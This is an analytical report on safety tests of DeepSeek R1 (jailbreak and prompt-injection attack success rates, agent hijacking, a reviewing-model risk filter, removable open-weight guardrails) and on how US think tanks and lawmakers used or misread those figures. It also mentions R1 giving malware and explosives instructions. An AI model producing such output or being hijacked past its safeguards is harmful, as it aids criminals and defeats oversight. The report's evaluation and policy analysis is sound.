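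DeepSeek also tested R1 with and without its "risk control system", which has a language model review each answer against a list of safety standards. In these in-house tests, R1 gave unsafe answers more than 20% of the time without the system and around 10% of the time with it. The rate for o1, which refused roughly half of the prompts, was also about 10%. Without the system, then, R1 gave unsafe answers about twice as often as o1, which is close to the twofold gap between the two models' average scores in Enkrypt's report. However, DeepSeek chose the prompts and had an interest in the result.

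DeepSeek gave R1 some safety training. It used 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe to train a second model, which scored R1's answers during training. But DeepSeek used those scores, along with others for general helpfulness, only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of the model, says R1 did not have extensive safety training. It also found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but lacks the extended reasoning training. Cisco had suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety. That is possible, but none of these tests separates the effect of learning to reason from that of doing too little safety work afterwards. Enkrypt's success in retraining a distilled model makes the second explanation at least plausible.

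The risk control system is part of DeepSeek's official service, not the weights, so people who download R1 don't get it. DeepSeek printed the instructions for its reviewing model in the paper, so a competent engineering team could build something similar, but hobbyists may not bother and criminals would have no reason to. In January 2025, KELA got its malware and explosives instructions even from DeepSeek's own chatbot, so either the system missed them or DeepSeek introduced or strengthened it later.

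## What policy writers argued from the findings

Within six weeks, two Washington think tanks had used Enkrypt's results to support policy proposals. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) repeated the 11-times figure in arguing for a ban on DeepSeek, but did not name Enkrypt. The Brookings Institution named Enkrypt and cited its report in arguing for a permanent government testing agency. Most later writers on Chinese AI relied on other tests or made arguments that did not depend on safety testing.

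### The case for a ban

In *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, written for CSIS in February 2025, Matt Pearl, Julia Brock and Anoosh Kumar pointed out that R1's open weights let users alter even its safety training. CSIS accepted that developers can make open models secure with strong guardrails, but argued that R1's were so weak that attackers had little to get past. American companies keep their leading models behind programming interfaces, where they can watch for misuse, and work with government testers. CSIS concluded that R1 lets criminals do things that American models largely prevent, such as writing working ransomware without technical skill. It added that the security company Check Point had found criminal networks already using DeepSeek to write programs that steal passwords and payment details.

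The rest of CSIS's argument is about China. DeepSeek's terms of service place it under Chinese law, and it stores user data in China. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, without the legal process a democracy would demand. CSIS therefore wanted President Trump to declare DeepSeek a significant threat to national security and ban it under the law Congress passed to deal with TikTok.

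CSIS also suggested that allied governments afraid of angering Beijing could prohibit any AI model that neglected safety or threatened privacy, wherever it came from. Weak guardrails matter more to this proposal than to the American ban, because they let a government justify a prohibition without mentioning China.

### The errors in CSIS's figures

In a policy paper, the think tank CSIS wrote that DeepSeek was 11 times more likely to be "exploited by cybercriminals" than "other AI models" in general, and attributed the figure only to "further research". CSIS almost certainly took this unsupported claim from the technology site TechRadar, whose story opens with the same wording.

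The other error did more damage to the argument. CSIS wrote that GPT-4o "blocked 86 percent of harmful prompts" in Cisco's test and that Google's Gemini blocked 64%, but Cisco reported attack success rates, not the share of prompts blocked. If GPT-4o had blocked 86%, its attack success rate would have been 14%, well below the 26% that TechRadar gave for o1-preview, the best model in the test. CX Today, in *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its “Safety and Security”*, also read Cisco's graph as showing that R1 did not do "considerably worse" than GPT-4o. For Gemini, HackSignal gives 64% as the attack success rate in *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing*. HackSignal is a weak source, and its figure for Claude conflicts with Capacity Media's, but its reading of the Gemini figure fits Cisco's measure.

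CSIS had therefore confused the share of attacks that GPT-4o and Gemini blocked with the share that succeeded. GPT-4o blocked about 7 of Cisco's 50 prompts, not the 43 that CSIS's version implies, and Gemini blocked about 18, not 32. The gap between R1 and GPT-4o was 14 percentage points, not 86.

Without these figures, CSIS could still have said that R1 failed on every prompt and that one American model, o1-preview, did far better, but not that Western models in general resisted such prompts. Check Point's report is better evidence of criminal use than any ratio between test scores, although CSIS acknowledged that criminals had misused American models too.

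The points about Chinese law and data don't depend on a safety test. They are a reasonable basis for restricting the app, especially on government devices, but not for restricting a copy of R1 that a company runs on its own machines, since that copy need not send anything to China. To justify restricting those copies, CSIS needs the claim about weak guardrails, and it got the numbers for that claim wrong.

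### The case for public testing

In *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (14 March 2025), Brookings called on Congress to permanently establish the US AI Safety Institute, then a temporary body within NIST, and to fund nonpartisan technical experts. It argued that companies racing to build capable models may neglect safety, and that customers need reliable information to reward the companies that don't.

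Brookings offered DeepSeek as "some evidence" of such neglect, citing Enkrypt. It avoided TechRadar's mistake by listing the kinds of bad output Enkrypt had tested for without giving the ratios. But it also wrote that R1 was more likely to produce biased content than comparable American models, which was true in comparison with Claude 3 Opus but not with GPT-4o or o1. Brookings called the disclosure a "public service" to businesses considering the model, much as Enkrypt's own report had presented it.

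Brookings modelled its proposal for general-purpose AI on NIST's work on facial recognition. Since 2017, developers have voluntarily submitted their algorithms to NIST, which ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different ages, sexes and racial backgrounds, and buyers can then compare products.

The American government can download an open-weight model and test it without asking, as CAISI later did with DeepSeek's, so it hardly matters that DeepSeek had little reason to volunteer. The institute had also already shown that it would report problems with American models. In November 2024 it published a test in which publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

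Enkrypt's report supports the Brookings proposal for a reason Brookings didn't mention. Enkrypt sells guardrails, and it published its results without the prompt counts or judging rules, so readers had to take the results on trust. A public agency with no product to sell could publish both.

CSIS partly agreed. Alongside the ban, it asked the White House to preserve a "narrow government role" in assessing the cybersecurity risks of AI models, through NIST or another agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and kept it as a testing body.

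### Standards or competition instead of a ban

Other writers opposed a ban or looked beyond DeepSeek. They were writing about Chinese AI in general, not replying to Enkrypt.

*China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argued that a ban on Chinese models would be unenforceable. Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, noted that dozens of sites offer copies of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, and that users can reach the hosted versions through intermediaries. A ban broad enough to work would also cover thousands of models that unconnected developers had built on Chinese ones. He proposed that the Commerce Department set minimum safety scores for every model that American cloud companies distribute, using tests such as CAISI's. The rule would apply to models from all countries, but he expected it to exclude many Chinese ones.

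Fedasiuk relied on CAISI's jailbreak results and on Cisco's 100% result, which he said had "independently validated" them. The two results point the same way, but Cisco's can't have validated CAISI's because Cisco published eight months earlier. Cisco also tested an earlier version of R1 than CAISI did.

His proposal also depends heavily on which test the government chooses. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in Cisco's later study of closed models, attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18.1% of the time with single messages and 73.4% of the time in longer conversations. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the figures were 2.7% and 24.7%. With a limit of 30%, both models would pass the single-message test, but Gemini 3 Pro would fail the longer-conversation test.

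In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2025) of the R Street Institute opposed containment on different grounds. He told a House subcommittee on 8 April 2025 that "analog era trade restrictions and export controls" would not stop Chinese progress. In his view, the country whose AI the world adopts will also spread its values, and China was winning users with cheap, effective models. He therefore wanted the United States to compete by encouraging open-source AI, attracting talent and replacing almost 1,000 state and local proposals with a national framework. He did not use guardrail tests in his argument, which leaves a gap because users can remove the guardrails from the open American models he wanted to promote, just as they can from R1.

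Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) took no side on a ban. It advised policymakers to base their decisions on a detailed understanding of how people use Chinese open-weight models. The Decoder reported its finding that 63% of new fine-tuned models (existing models adapted with further training) on the sharing site Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on Chinese ones. A test of the original R1 is a poor guide to such models because further training can weaken or repair their guardrails, as Enkrypt had shown when it retrained a distilled R1.

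### What lawmakers relied on

The House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked* in April 2025 and called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". The report's four main accusations were that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, manipulates answers to suit the Communist Party, very probably copied American models by training on their output, and appears to use Nvidia chips restricted from export to China. The committee recommended tighter export controls and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models, and neither the accusations nor the recommendations depended on R1 being easy to jailbreak.

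The committee did not cite Enkrypt. It cited the testing company Promptfoo for the claim that DeepSeek altered or suppressed 85% of answers on politically sensitive topics, and the mobile security company NowSecure for what the app collects. It cited Cisco's jailbreak post to support its statement that DeepSeek sends data to China. The post doesn't discuss that subject, but DeepSeek's privacy policy, cited in the same note, does support the statement. The committee came closest to Enkrypt's subject when it contrasted DeepSeek with American companies that "limit genuinely harmful content", citing Google's and OpenAI's own web pages about their filters rather than a test.

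Data was also the main worry at the hearing where Thierer testified. According to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, lawmakers were concerned that DeepSeek could harvest contracts, documents and financial records.

Governments that restricted the app gave similar reasons. CSIS attributed the restrictions in Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea to concerns about how the app managed data. TechRadar also described South Korea's inquiry as an investigation of data practices. NASA's block was in the news on 31 January, the day Enkrypt announced its results, so the results are very unlikely to have prompted it. These accounts do not mention jailbreak rates among the governments' reasons.

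### How CAISI's tests replaced company tests

By 2026, writers could use CAISI's evidence on the safety of Chinese models. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), put CAISI's 12-times figure for hijacked agents in the executive summary. Remler also used CAISI's results to show that political bias is in the models' weights and not just in DeepSeek's app. CAISI had run the models on its own machines, asked them 190 questions about Chinese politics, history and foreign relations, and measured how far the answers reflected party talking points. In Chinese, R1 scored 9.3% and its May 2025 update 25.7%, while American models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. In English, the original R1 scored 0.9%, below the American models, but the update scored 15.9%.

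Remler did not cite Enkrypt, though some of his sources had repeated its claims. He cited company blogs and the Infosecurity Magazine story that had included two of Enkrypt's ratios for a comparison between R1 and o1-preview on prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking. He also cited the CSIS article, but for its point about data passing through China.

| Work | Date | Main proposal | Safety tests of DeepSeek used |
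|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | February 2025 | ban under the TikTok law, with some federal testing | Cisco; Enkrypt's figure, unnamed |
| Brookings | March 2025 | permanent AI Safety Institute | Enkrypt |
| Thierer | April 2025 | compete and promote open models | none |
| House Select Committee on China | April 2025 | export controls and a federal purchasing ban | none on guardrails |
| Fedasiuk | April 2026 | minimum standards for models on American clouds | CAISI, Cisco |
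| Remler | June 2026 | faster and broader federal testing | CAISI, several companies |

CAISI's main advantages were that it had nothing to sell and that it tested successive Chinese models, so writers could follow changes over time. Remler wanted it to publish an assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, with $10–20 million a year in funding. The proposal was close to an earlier one from Brookings, but aimed at China. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article from CNAS in Just Security, counted five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025. It opposed both banning the models and ignoring their risks, though it also called for the United States to "degrade" China's AI developers.

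Remler argued that policymakers should look at what Chinese models can do, rather than how they rank against American ones. Rankings, he wrote, make Americans complacent when their lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. But the 12-times figure in his summary is itself a comparison with American models, and like Enkrypt's figure of 11, it doesn't show how often the attacks succeeded.

### Where the positions part

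The writers disagree about whether weak guardrails are a problem with Chinese models or with open-weight models. CSIS blamed both R1's openness and the Communist Party's desire for speed. Remler accepted that anyone can cheaply strip the guardrails from an open model, including an American one, but argued that Chinese developers start with weaker ones. Some of his evidence suggests that the effort put into each release matters more than the country. On one set of harmful biology questions, refusal rates fell in later releases from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan models and from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao models. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the drop. Nationality can't explain such a swing within one company, and Brookings would have expected public testing to lead to the recovery. Chinese models also aren't always the worst. SiliconANGLE reported that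 in an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, the highest attack success rate was 92.78%, against a model from the French company Mistral.

If openness is the main problem, a consistent rule would have to restrict open American models too, which Thierer would strongly oppose. If the problem is neglect, minimum standards make more sense than a ban on one country's products.

They also differ on how well refusal rates predict real harm. A model that answers dangerous questions is a serious threat only if its answers help. CSIS wrote that American models had made cyberattacks more efficient but had not made new kinds possible. Brookings cited a 2024 RAND study suggesting that chatbots might give unskilled attackers no more help with biological weapons than the internet did, though it warned that better models could change this. Remler tried to measure ability separately and found that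 R1 could handle simple hacking exercises but needed human guidance for complex ones. R1 scored 38.6% on a test of practical virology, against a human average of 22.6%.

Good guardrails don't always prevent serious misuse. Remler described a case in which hackers, probably Chinese, used Anthropic's Claude to run an almost fully automated spying campaign. Anthropic could detect this because Claude ran on a service it controlled, whereas nobody can monitor a downloaded copy of R1. Monitoring is probably a stronger argument for closed models than refusal rates are. Fedasiuk pointed to malware that requests new code from Alibaba's Qwen models during an attack, which shows that criminals use Chinese models but not how much the models helped them. None of these writers had evidence linking a model's refusal rate to the amount of crime committed with it.

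The last disagreement is about what a ban could cover. The TikTok law applies to foreign-controlled applications, so using it against DeepSeek could stop the app from collecting Americans' data, but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep running them. The House committee's purchasing ban would cover models as well as apps, but only in the federal government. Remler argued that even local copies are risky, because they keep the model's political bias and its vulnerability to hijacking. He wanted the government to write testing guidelines for the American cloud companies that host Chinese models, and Fedasiuk would also impose minimum standards at the hosting stage. Either approach could protect ordinary business customers, but a criminal could still use a copy of R1 saved on a private computer.
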